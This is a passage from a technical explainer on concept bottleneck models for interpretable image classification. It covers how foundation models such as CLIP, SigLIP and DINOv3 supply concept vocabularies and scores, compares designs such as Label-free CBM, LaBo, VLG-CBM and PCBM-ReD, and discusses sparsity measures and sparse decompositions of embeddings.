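# Concept bottleneck models and pretrained foundation models for interpretable image classification

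## Image classifiers, concepts and pretrained models

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions or billions of numbers without names. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier in which the numbers at one step do have names. It first scores properties that people have words for, such as "striped" or "hooked bill", and then chooses the class from those scores alone. These properties are called concepts, and the score for one concept on one image is a concept score. The main alternative is to leave a large pretrained model as it is, which usually gives higher accuracy, and explain its decisions by other means. The two approaches share most of their components.

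### From pixels to a class

A classifier works in two steps. An encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length that represents the image. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe an encoder from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A linear layer then turns the embedding $z$ into a class. For each class $k$ it holds a list of weights $w_k$, as long as the embedding, and an offset $b_k$, and it computes

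$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

The classifier computes a score $s_k$ for each class $k$ by multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight for that class and adding up the products. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function can convert the scores into probabilities: $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_l e^{s_l}$.

A person cannot interpret either step. The encoder is too large, and although the linear layer only multiplies and adds, the numbers it multiplies mean nothing to a reader. Training did not require any number in the embedding to match a property that people have a word for. "Yellow belly" may be spread over hundreds of positions, each of which may also respond to many other things. For 200 bird species and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the layer has 819,200 weights to interpret. The size of a number in the embedding also does not show its importance. In their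 largest models, Siméoni and colleagues found a few positions with extremely high values on every image, but deleting those positions after training made no significant difference to the results.

### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea of predicting human-named concepts from an image, then predicting the class from those concepts. Researchers had used this idea around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks had since overtaken it in accuracy. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit departs from the human annotation of its concept. A final classifier turns the scores from this layer, called the concept layer or bottleneck, into the prediction. The whole model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to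 concept scores and $f$ maps those scores to a class. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on knee x-rays, with ten clinical findings such as bone spurs as concepts, and on bird photographs, with 112 attributes of plumage and shape. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can make an intervention, which means overwriting that score and running the final classifier again.

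### Three kinds of pretrained model

The 2020 bird model started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, have since replaced such networks as the starting point. Three kinds matter for image classification, and they differ mainly in how they use text.

Image-text models learn from pictures and their captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowering its similarity to the other captions in the batch.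 Google DeepMind's SigLIP is instead trained to classify each combination of image and text separately as matching or not, which saves memory and works better than CLIP's objective in small batches (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*). Its successor, SigLIP 2, adds training tasks that include predicting masked content. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), these tasks improve how well the model locates things in the image.

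Image-only models train without captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 train a student network to match a teacher, which is a running average of the student's own earlier states. The two receive different crops of the same photograph, and some patches are hidden from the student, so it must learn what the crops have in common. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion public Instagram images and added existing research collections. The resulting encoder is strong but has no link to language, so a researcher who wants to search its output for "yellow belly" must first attach a text encoder and align the two. This works reasonably well. *TIPSv2* (2026), which presents a rival image-text model, reports 82.3% on ImageNet for a mid-sized DINOv3 with text attached and no training on the ImageNet labels.

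Multimodal language models take images and text and answer in text. Most of them contain an image-text model. The LLaVA series and Molmo, two open families, use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output through a small connector into a language model. The encoder limits the visual information available to the language model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that switching to a stronger encoder raised fine-grained classification scores by 4.5 percentage points, provided the connector had been trained beforehand. Encoders from SigLIP 2, another image-text model, take the top places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), so image-text models are still in use, often as parts of larger models.

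A multimodal language model can classify images, but its free-text replies have to be converted into classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on how this is done. Even with all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt, the models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was 43.4% when such replies were counted as errors, and 52.7% when each was mapped to the nearest class name in a text embedding space.

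### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

There are two standard ways to get a class out of an embedding without retraining the encoder. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. The text encoder embeds a description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and the model picks the class whose description lies closest to the image. Closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $x$ and the text embedding $t_k$:

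$$\cos(x, t_k) = \frac{x \cdot t_k}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert} .$$

CLIP divides these similarities by a learned constant and applies softmax. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users of SigLIP typically do the same, although SigLIP is trained to make a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and text match. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is a linear classifier. Its weights $w_k$ are the text embeddings, which the text encoder produces from words, so they don't have to be learned from labelled images.

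CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching a well-known network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. It was much weaker on specialised tasks such as counting objects, recognising traffic signs and detecting tumours. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the text, and a class name on its own can be ambiguous, as "crane" could be a bird or a machine. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such sentences added another 3.5.

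In this formula, $t_k$ can also describe a concept instead of a class. If the text is "a bird with a yellow belly", the similarity can serve as a concept score. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examines VLM-supervised CBMs, which use this approach. In these models, a vision-language model (VLM), meaning any pretrained model that relates images to text, supplies the concept labels or scores in place of human annotators.

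A linear probe uses labelled examples to train only the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. With enough labels, it is usually more accurate than zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues found CLIP's zero-shot accuracy 10 to 25 points below that of a fully trained linear probe on most datasets. With few labels, zero-shot classification can be more accurate, since zero-shot CLIP matched, on average, a probe trained on four examples of each class. Siméoni and colleagues report linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet of 89.1% for SigLIP 2, 88.4% for DINOv3 and 87.3% for DINOv2. They also report 92.4% for DINOv3 on 200 bird species. Accuracies like these are the baseline for any concept layer added to one of these encoders.

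### Explanations inside and outside the prediction

If a network passes its embedding to two separate linear layers, one that scores concepts and one that predicts the species, the concept scores have no effect on the species prediction. A score such as "yellow belly: 0.9" can look like the reason for the prediction "goldfinch", but setting that score to zero leaves the species unchanged. Koh and colleagues make this point about models that predict concepts as a side task. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the class depends on both the concept scores and the image. Editing a concept score then has some effect, but information about the same concept still reaches the class prediction through the image.

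Other methods explain a prediction after the model has made it. One finds a direction in the embedding that corresponds to a concept and measures how much the prediction changes as the embedding moves along it. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These methods depend on what the model has learned. Koh and colleagues trained linear detectors for the 112 bird attributes on a layer of an ordinary bird classifier. The detectors were wrong on 9.3% of the attribute labels, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the concept bottleneck models. That classifier is old and small by current standards, so the gap may well be narrower for an encoder like DINOv3.

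A CBM computes concept scores from an image and predicts the class from those scores. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, expresses this as conditional independence, $y \perp x \mid c$, meaning that once the concept scores $c$ are known, the image $x$ adds nothing more to the prediction $y$. The architecture therefore guarantees explanation faithfulness, which means that the scores shown to the reader are the ones that produced the class. It cannot guarantee concept faithfulness, which means that a score labelled "yellow belly" rises and falls with the presence of yellow bellies. A score may also carry information about the class beyond what its name means, which researchers call leakage. Leakage misleads readers about what the scores represent, even though the model still computes every class from them.

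Most recent CBMs contain a foundation model. Knab and colleagues found that newer work relies increasingly on CLIP as the encoder, and on language models and VLMs to choose and detect the concepts. In the simplest designs, the concept scores are CLIP similarities, and the final classifier is a linear layer on top of them. Removing the concept layer and training the linear layer directly on the embedding gives a linear probe on the same encoder. Sparse autoencoders can be used with a foundation model alone or in a CBM, and some CBMs use their features as the concept layer. A designer has to decide whether every prediction should pass through named concepts, but the pretraining can be the same in both cases.

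The case for a concept layer is strongest where people want to trace or correct a model's decisions, and weaker where they only want a description of the image. Knab and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes a living room for a bedroom after scoring the concept "bed" at 0.8 when there is no bed. A user might want to see that score, to know that it, and not something else in the picture, caused the mistake, and to set it to zero and have the model answer "living room". Seeing the score requires only a concept detector, which can run beside any classifier. Tracing the decision requires scores that the classifier actually used, and few enough of them for a person to follow. Correcting the decision also requires the final classifier to respond sensibly to the new value.

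### The datasets

Testing a concept bottleneck model requires images labelled with both concepts and classes. The usual choice is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no attribute labels, each given by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and the workers disagreed over such things as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, for example, all crows were given black wings. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left the 112 now in common use. The resulting labels describe the species and may be wrong for a particular photograph, for instance when a branch hides the belly or a female differs from the male. A model that recognised only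 the species could predict all 112 labels correctly, so high concept accuracy on CUB is weaker evidence than it seems that a model detects the concepts in the image.

CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 manually annotated attributes, such as glasses, hair colour and smiling. Debole and colleagues had models predict the gender attribute from the other 39. They also used Shapes3d, a synthetic set of rendered objects with 42 concepts for shape, colour, size, viewing angle and background. The program that draws each picture sets its concepts, so the labels contain no annotator error. However, the pictures look unlike the photographs used to train pretrained models, so a poor score on them may be weak evidence of how a model handles real images.

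ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is the standard test of accuracy, but its standard labels name only the class and are unreliable. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the test images of 625 classes and found that 38% showed objects from more than one class and 4% had no correct ImageNet label. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the best supervised classifier stayed at 90%. A difference of a point or two between methods on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

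The lack of concept labels is the more serious limitation here. A CBM for ImageNet can list concepts beside every prediction, but there are no reference labels to check them against. Class accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts are right. Debole and colleagues gave all their models the same vocabulary as the human annotators so that they could compare concept scores with annotations for each concept. They found that VLM-supervised CBMs often predicted the right class from concept scores that disagreed with the annotations.

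## How a concept bottleneck model is built

Building a CBM requires choosing a concept vocabulary (the list of concepts in the concept layer) and finding a way to detect each concept in an image. Knab and colleagues call choosing the concepts "semantics" and detecting them "grounding". The 2020 models relied on human annotators for both, and later designs differ mainly in which pretrained model they use for each.

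### Two functions and two losses

Write $f$ for the concept extractor, which gives an image $x$ its $k$ concept scores, and $g$ for the final classifier:

$$\hat{c} = f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\hat{c}) = g(f(x)) .$$

Koh and colleagues use the two letters the other way round, which is why their formula reads $f(g(x))$. Each training example consists of an image $x$, its concept labels $c$ and its class $y$. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. For yes-or-no concepts it is usually binary cross-entropy,

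$$L_C = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[\, c_j \log \hat{c}_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-\hat{c}_j) \,\big],$$

which is small when present concepts score near 1 and absent ones near 0. The class loss is $L_Y = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses. In independent training, $f$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $g$ learns to predict the class from the human labels. The two parts first meet at test time, when $g$ receives scores containing fractions and mistakes that it never encountered in training. Sequential training fits $f$ first and then trains $g$ on the scores that $f$ produces, so $g$ can learn to put less weight on concepts that $f$ often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

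$$\sum_i \big[\, L_Y(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(f(x_i),\, c_i) \,\big] .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the class loss. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with one narrow layer, and as it grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the best species accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. Joint training had the lowest species error of the three training methods, but it also uses the class loss to train $f$, which can cause leakage.

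Sequential and joint models also pass $g$ each concept unit's logit, which is its raw output before the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Logits of 4 and 9 both mean "almost certainly present", with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9999, but $g$ can use the large gap between the logits to tell classes apart, even though the concept's name gives a reader no way to interpret that gap.

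### Reading a prediction concept by concept

Suppose a model separates two bird species using three concepts. On one photograph it scores yellow belly at 0.9, black crown at 0.1 and hooked bill at 0.2. The final classifier is linear, with weights of (2, −1, 0) for class A and (0, 2, 1) for class B, and no offsets. Each concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight.

| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
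|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Black crown | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hooked bill | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | | 0.4 |

The model predicts A, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities of 79% for A and 21% for B. Nearly all of A's total comes from the yellow belly. Subtracting B's contributions from A's shows why the model chose A over B. The belly puts A ahead by 1.8, and the crown and bill reduce that lead by 0.3 and 0.2, leaving 1.3. This explains exactly how the scores led to the prediction, but not why $f$ gave the belly 0.9.

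When scores run from 0 to 1, a concept absent from the image contributes almost nothing, although its absence is often informative. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) therefore rescales each concept's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. If black crown averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a score of 0.1 would become −1. Multiplying this by A's weight of −1 would add 1 to A's total, and the explanation would list it as "NOT black crown". For one correctly identified red-headed woodpecker, the explanation from the paper's bird model was mainly the red head, but also included the lack of a rosy breast.

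### From annotators to pretrained models, 2022 to 2024

The 2020 method requires concept labels for the training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this requirement by freezing a trained network and looking for the concepts in its embeddings. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, usually from a different dataset. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept's vector $v_j$, and the concept score measures how far the image embedding $z$ extends along it:

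$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{z \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2} .$$

Their skin-lesion model used eight such concepts, taken from a separate dermatology dataset. If there are no labelled examples, CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name can serve as $v_j$. The concepts are then drawn from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, using five relations such as "has a" and "part of". For "cat", these relations give concepts such as whiskers and sharp claws. This method gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Text embeddings work only with CLIP's own image encoder or a similar one. In both versions, the last step is to train a sparse linear classifier on the scores.

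When the vocabulary was too poor for the task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second linear layer $r$ that works directly on the embedding, making the class scores $g(\hat{c}) + r(z)$. They fitted $r$ after fixing $g$ so that $r$ would supply only what the concepts had missed. They report that $r$ changes predictions mostly where the concepts had given the wrong class, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the vocabulary is inadequate. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) object that the result is effectively an ordinary classifier combined with a CBM. The objection holds because the concept scores no longer fully explain a prediction.

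Yang and colleagues also point out that ConceptNet covers specialised subjects poorly. A language model can be asked about almost any class, so Oikarinen and colleagues used one to generate concepts for their Label-free CBM. For each class, they asked GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognising it, things commonly found around it, and broader categories that include it. They ran each prompt twice, pooled the answers, and shortened the list with five filters. The table tracks their CIFAR-10 vocabulary, which started at 177 concepts.

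| Filter | Examples of what it removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Text similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Text similarity above 0.9 to another concept | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Weak CLIP response even on the best-matching images | "passengers", "long legs" | 147 |
| Poor match between the trained concept unit and CLIP | five further concepts | 142 |

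The second filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". The fourth is supposed to remove concepts that are missing from the data, but it removed "legs" and "long legs" for a dataset with classes for horses and deer. It measures whether CLIP responds to the phrase, which can differ from whether the concept appears in the images. Switching off one filter at a time hardly changed accuracy, except in one ImageNet run that the researchers could not make sparse enough. The filters make the explanations more readable, which class accuracy does not measure.

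The concept scores come from a new linear layer on top of any frozen encoder. CLIP first computes its similarity between every training image and every concept. This gives each concept $j$ a column of numbers $P_j$ with one entry per image. Each unit of the new layer produces a column $q_j$ of its own, and training makes the two columns agree by maximising

$$\mathrm{sim}(q_j, P_j) = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{P}_j^{\,3} \rVert} ,$$

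where the bar stands for rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Cubing gives the strongest matches most of the influence. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27, and an image one standard deviation above it enters as 1. The fifth filter drops any unit whose agreement on held-out images is below 0.45. CLIP acts only as a teacher here, and the finished model runs without it. With up to 20 hours of computing on one graphics card per dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues built what they describe as the first CBM for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts.

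LaBo, which Yang and colleagues published at about the same time, uses CLIP similarities directly as concept scores, so training adjusts only the final classifier. Most of the effort goes into building the vocabulary. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases such as "brown head with white stripes", and a text search deletes class names from the phrases. The prompts sometimes needed adjusting by hand. For example, GPT-3 described the flower "bird of paradise" as a bird. LaBo then selects the same number of phrases for each class, at each step adding the phrase that most increases the sum of two weighted terms.

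One term in LaBo's selection objective rewards phrases that separate the classes. It takes the average CLIP similarity between a phrase and the training images of each class, and converts these averages into shares that add up to 1. The phrase's score is the sum of $p \log p$ over the shares $p$, which is highest when one class has nearly all of the total. With two classes, a phrase split evenly scores −0.69 and one split 90 to 10 scores −0.33. The other term rewards coverage by adding, for every candidate phrase, its similarity to the closest phrase already chosen, which discourages choosing several versions of "brown head". Because of the first term, the selection uses class labels and favours phrases that CLIP associates with few classes, whether or not those phrases describe what is in the picture.

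Both designs depend on CLIP to determine whether a phrase fits an image. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches a given phrase. A language model proposes the candidate concepts, as in Label-free CBM. If the detector finds a concept in an image with enough confidence, the image gets the label 1 for that concept, and otherwise 0. Concepts that never receive a box are removed from the vocabulary. The concept layer then learns from these labels with the binary cross-entropy given above, as it would from human labels. Training also includes crops of single boxes, labelled only with the concept in the box, to give the layer more varied examples.

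The labels are flawed because the detector searches each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that training on these labels is nearly the same as training on the classes themselves. If the language model lists "red crest" only for a woodpecker, a cardinal with a red crest gets the label 0, and the unit called "red crest" learns to detect the woodpecker. Searching every image for every concept avoids the problem, but they estimate that it would take about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

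### Why language models propose concepts that images cannot show

Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of Label-free CBM. In vocabularies for photographs of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which a photograph could show but these do not. Both kinds of error arise because the language model receives only the name of the class. Its output reflects what people write about that class, such as how a dish tastes or how a bird behaves. It has no information about how the photographers framed their pictures or what the encoder can distinguish. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, mention colour and spatial relationships as features that an encoder may fail to capture.

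Most of the standard filters compare text with text, and a phrase like "loud music" passes them because it is short and unlike any class name. Even the filter based on CLIP did not catch it, because CLIP returns a similarity for any phrase and any image. The phrase can also help the classifier, since CLIP may well score it higher for images of nightclubs than for images of libraries. In that case it would get a weight and appear in explanations, where a reader would take it as a statement about sound.

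The list also varies between runs and may omit important concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that automatic vocabularies would work best in collaboration with a human expert. For medical datasets that already have concept labels, they recommend methods that use those labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the basic procedure, with three prompts per class, each run twice, and the same limits of 30 characters and 0.85 similarity to a class name. To compare vocabularies from separate runs, it counts two concepts as the same when their text similarity exceeds 0.75.

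### Concepts from the images and from the encoder

Much recent work reverses the order, finding patterns in the data first and naming them afterwards. In principle this removes the two faults just described, since a pattern found in the images must be visible and present in them, but the name given to it can still be wrong.

*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses pieces of training images as concepts. A segmentation or detection model outlines objects and parts in about 50 images per class, and the method crops each one out and embeds it with CLIP. K-means clustering sorts the crops into groups, usually 2,048, and the average embedding of each group becomes one concept. A new image's score for a concept is the projection of the image's embedding onto that average, using the same formula as Post-hoc CBM. Training adjusts only the final classifier. Clustering and training together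 take between five minutes and two hours on one graphics card.

Concepts don't need names in this design, but each can take the common English word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to it. A reader who doubts the word can look at the crops. Users can also remove concepts before training by using text embeddings. To exclude "stone", for instance, the user embeds the word and deletes every concept whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. This could stop a model from recognising an animal by the ground it stands on, provided that CLIP connects the word with the right crops.

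Gong and colleagues' design, PCBM-ReD, takes the concepts from the encoder instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits CLIP's image embeddings into many features, and a multimodal language model describes the training images on which each feature is strongest. A text-only model then condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases and grades them. The model is instructed to give high grades only to phrases that describe something visible, help to separate the classes and avoid shortcuts such as the background. A selection algorithm then adds phrases one at a time, choosing the phrase whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts.

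The scores come from the same rebuilding. The method writes each image embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings $t_j$ of the chosen phrases, plus a remainder:

$$z = \sum_j a_j t_j + \epsilon ,$$

allowing only a few of the $a_j$ to differ from zero. It throws the remainder $\epsilon$ away and trains a linear layer $W$ on the sum. The class scores are then $\sum_j a_j (W^\top t_j) + b$, so $a_j$ acts as the concept score and $W^\top t_j$ holds that concept's weights for all the classes. These scores do not mean quite the same as in the other designs. Each $a_j$ depends on which other phrases are in the sum. If "yellow bird" already accounts for most of the yellow in an embedding, "yellow belly" may get a score of zero on a bird whose belly is plainly yellow. A zero here means that the phrase added too little to the reconstruction, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the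 belly is some other colour.

To build the Mechanistic CBM, De Santis and colleagues also start with an SAE, but they apply it to a classifier already trained on the task, so they do not need CLIP. They remove features that rarely activate. For each remaining feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it and ten that do not, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ask for a short name. They choose half of the non-activating images to look as similar as possible to the activating ones, so that the name has to be specific. They merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.

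Once the SAE features have names, De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer instead of using the SAE's own output as the concept score, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature detects. They train the layer on labels from GPT-4.1, which marks up to 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, as showing the concept or not. If a name is slightly wrong, the layer learns the concept as GPT-4.1 labelled it, and the original feature no longer affects the prediction. Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. PCBM-ReD also uses the SAE features only to find the vocabulary, and computes its scores from the text embeddings of the phrases.

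### A final classifier made from words

All of these designs train the final classifier on labelled images. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis instead calculate it from text in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start with a frozen image classifier and a text encoder that has never processed an image. A small network learns to map the classifier's embedding $z$ to a point $\tilde{z}$ in the text encoder's space, using the frozen classifier's output as its training target. If the classifier gives an image 80% goldfish and 20% tench, the mapped point's similarities to "an image of a goldfish" and "an image of a tench" should produce the same percentages. This step needs images but no labels, although the frozen classifier was originally trained with labels. Averaged over the classifiers they tested, the mapping reduced accuracy by about 0.2 points.

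The vocabulary consists of 20,000 common English words, minus the class names, their synonyms and their parent categories. Let the rows of a matrix $C$ be the text embeddings of these words and the rows of $U$ those of the class names. The concept scores are $C\tilde{z}$, the similarities between the mapped image and each word. The weights of the final classifier are $UC^\top$, the similarities between each class name and each word. Together they give the class scores

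$$s = U C^\top C\, \tilde{z} .$$

The closer the text encoder places a word to "goldfish", the more that word counts towards "goldfish". No step after the mapping involves training, so a user can replace the vocabulary at any time by embedding a new list of words.

The formula also shows that the individual words constrain the prediction very little, because the vocabulary enters only through the product $C^\top C$, a square matrix whose size depends on the text encoder and not on the number of words. If that matrix were the identity, the class scores would be $U\tilde{z}$, the same as with no concepts. Two different vocabularies that produced the same matrix would give identical predictions with different explanations. The concept scores also may not reflect what is visible in the image, because the mapping was trained only to place images in relation to class names. A goldfish photograph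 may score high on "fins" even when the fins are out of the frame, because the text encoder places that word near "goldfish".

Side by side, the eight designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Source of the vocabulary | Source of the concept scores | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Labelled example images or ConceptNet | Projection onto concept vectors | Vectors learned from examples; final classifier |
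| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 and five filters | A layer trained to match CLIP similarities | Concept layer; final classifier |
| LaBo | GPT-3 and a selection algorithm | CLIP similarities | Final classifier |
| VLG-CBM | A language model and an object detector | A layer trained on the detector's labels | Concept layer; final classifier |
| DCBM | Clusters of image crops | Projection onto cluster averages | Final classifier |
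| PCBM-ReD | SAE features described by language models | Coefficients of a sparse sum | SAE; final classifier |
| Mechanistic CBM | SAE features named by GPT-4.1 | A layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels | SAE; concept layer; final classifier |
| Sammani and colleagues | 20,000 common words | Similarity of the mapped image to each word | Mapping into text space |

### Keeping the number of concepts readable

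The bird example had six weights. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, with 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, has 4.5 million, and nobody can follow a prediction that adds up 4,505 contributions. Most designs therefore train the final classifier with a penalty on its weights. With $W$ for the weights and $b$ for the offsets, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_Y(W\hat{c}_i + b,\; y_i) \;+\; \mu \Big[\, \alpha \lVert W \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2} \lVert W \rVert_2^2 \,\Big] .$$

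The expression in brackets is the elastic net. Its first term sums the absolute values of the weights, and its second sums their squares. The first term produces zeros. It adds $\mu\alpha$ to the loss for each unit a weight moves from zero, even when the weight is small, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the class loss by more than that. The squared term has almost no effect near zero and only shrinks large weights. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 and chose $\mu$ so that each class kept between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. On ImageNet, 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights were nonzero. A stronger penalty gives shorter explanations and usually lower accuracy.

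Some designs control sparsity differently or not at all. PCBM-ReD limits how many concepts have a non-zero score on each image and leaves the weights unrestricted. LaBo passes its weights through softmax, which makes them all positive, so no concept drops out and none can count as evidence against a class. In Sammani and colleagues' model, the weights are text similarities, so almost every one of the 20,000 words contributes something to every class. An explanation that lists only the top few words therefore omits thousands of small contributions, which may add up to more than the ones it shows.

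To compare models at the same level of sparsity, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. The NEC is 2 in the bird example, since each class uses two of the three concepts. They also use a low NEC to limit leakage, because a classifier with enough concepts can do well even when the concepts are random.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, a model can use at most 15 concepts. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts the concepts needed to cover a fixed share, usually 95%, of the absolute contributions on each image. In the bird example, yellow belly supplies 1.8 of class A's total of 1.9, or 94.7%, which is just below the threshold, so A needs two concepts. NCC lets a class use many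 concepts overall, as long as each image needs only a few. This suits classes with varied images, such as pineapples in ImageNet, which are peeled in some photographs and growing in a field in others.

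## How a pretrained model's embedding is broken into readable features

A CBM puts a concept layer between the encoder and the class prediction. The main argument for omitting this layer is that a pretrained encoder already represents many concepts, each as a direction in its embedding space. If so, explaining the original classifier only requires finding those directions, and the classifier can stay unchanged.

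Suppose a method splits the embedding into a weighted sum and a remainder, as PCBM-ReD does, but with any directions $d_j$ in place of text embeddings: $z = \sum_j a_j d_j + \epsilon$. The list of weights $a_j$ is called the code, and it is sparse if most of the weights are zero. Substituting the sum into a linear classifier splits each class score into parts:

$$s_k = \sum_j a_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j) + w_k \cdot \epsilon + b_k .$$

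Each term of the sum is one direction's contribution to class $k$, like the yellow belly's in the bird example. The decomposition does not change the prediction. However, the directions may not match anything a person would call a concept, and the remainder may contain part of the reason for the prediction.

### Concepts as directions

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions under which a CLIP image embedding is exactly a sparse sum of text embeddings. Each image must contain only a few of the many possible concepts. The embedding must depend on those concepts and not on factors such as lighting and camera angle. It must also be linear in the concepts, so that the embedding of a dog on a beach is the embedding of "dog" plus that of "beach". The image encoder and the text encoder must map the same concept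 to the same point. Bhalla and colleagues regard linearity as the critical condition, and they do not claim that the conditions hold exactly.

They tested linearity by pasting two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image and finding the two weights that best rebuild the combined image's embedding from the embeddings of its parts. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the equal mixture that linearity predicts, but the cosine similarity between the rebuilt embedding and the real one was 0.76. With best-fitting weights, squaring the similarity gives the share of the real embedding's squared length that the two parts account for, about 58%. For joined captions the similarity was 0.88, which gives 77%. The test is also easy because the two pictures do not overlap. It does not show that embeddings add up as neatly for features of the same object, such as a bird's yellow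 belly and hooked bill.

### A sparse sum of text embeddings

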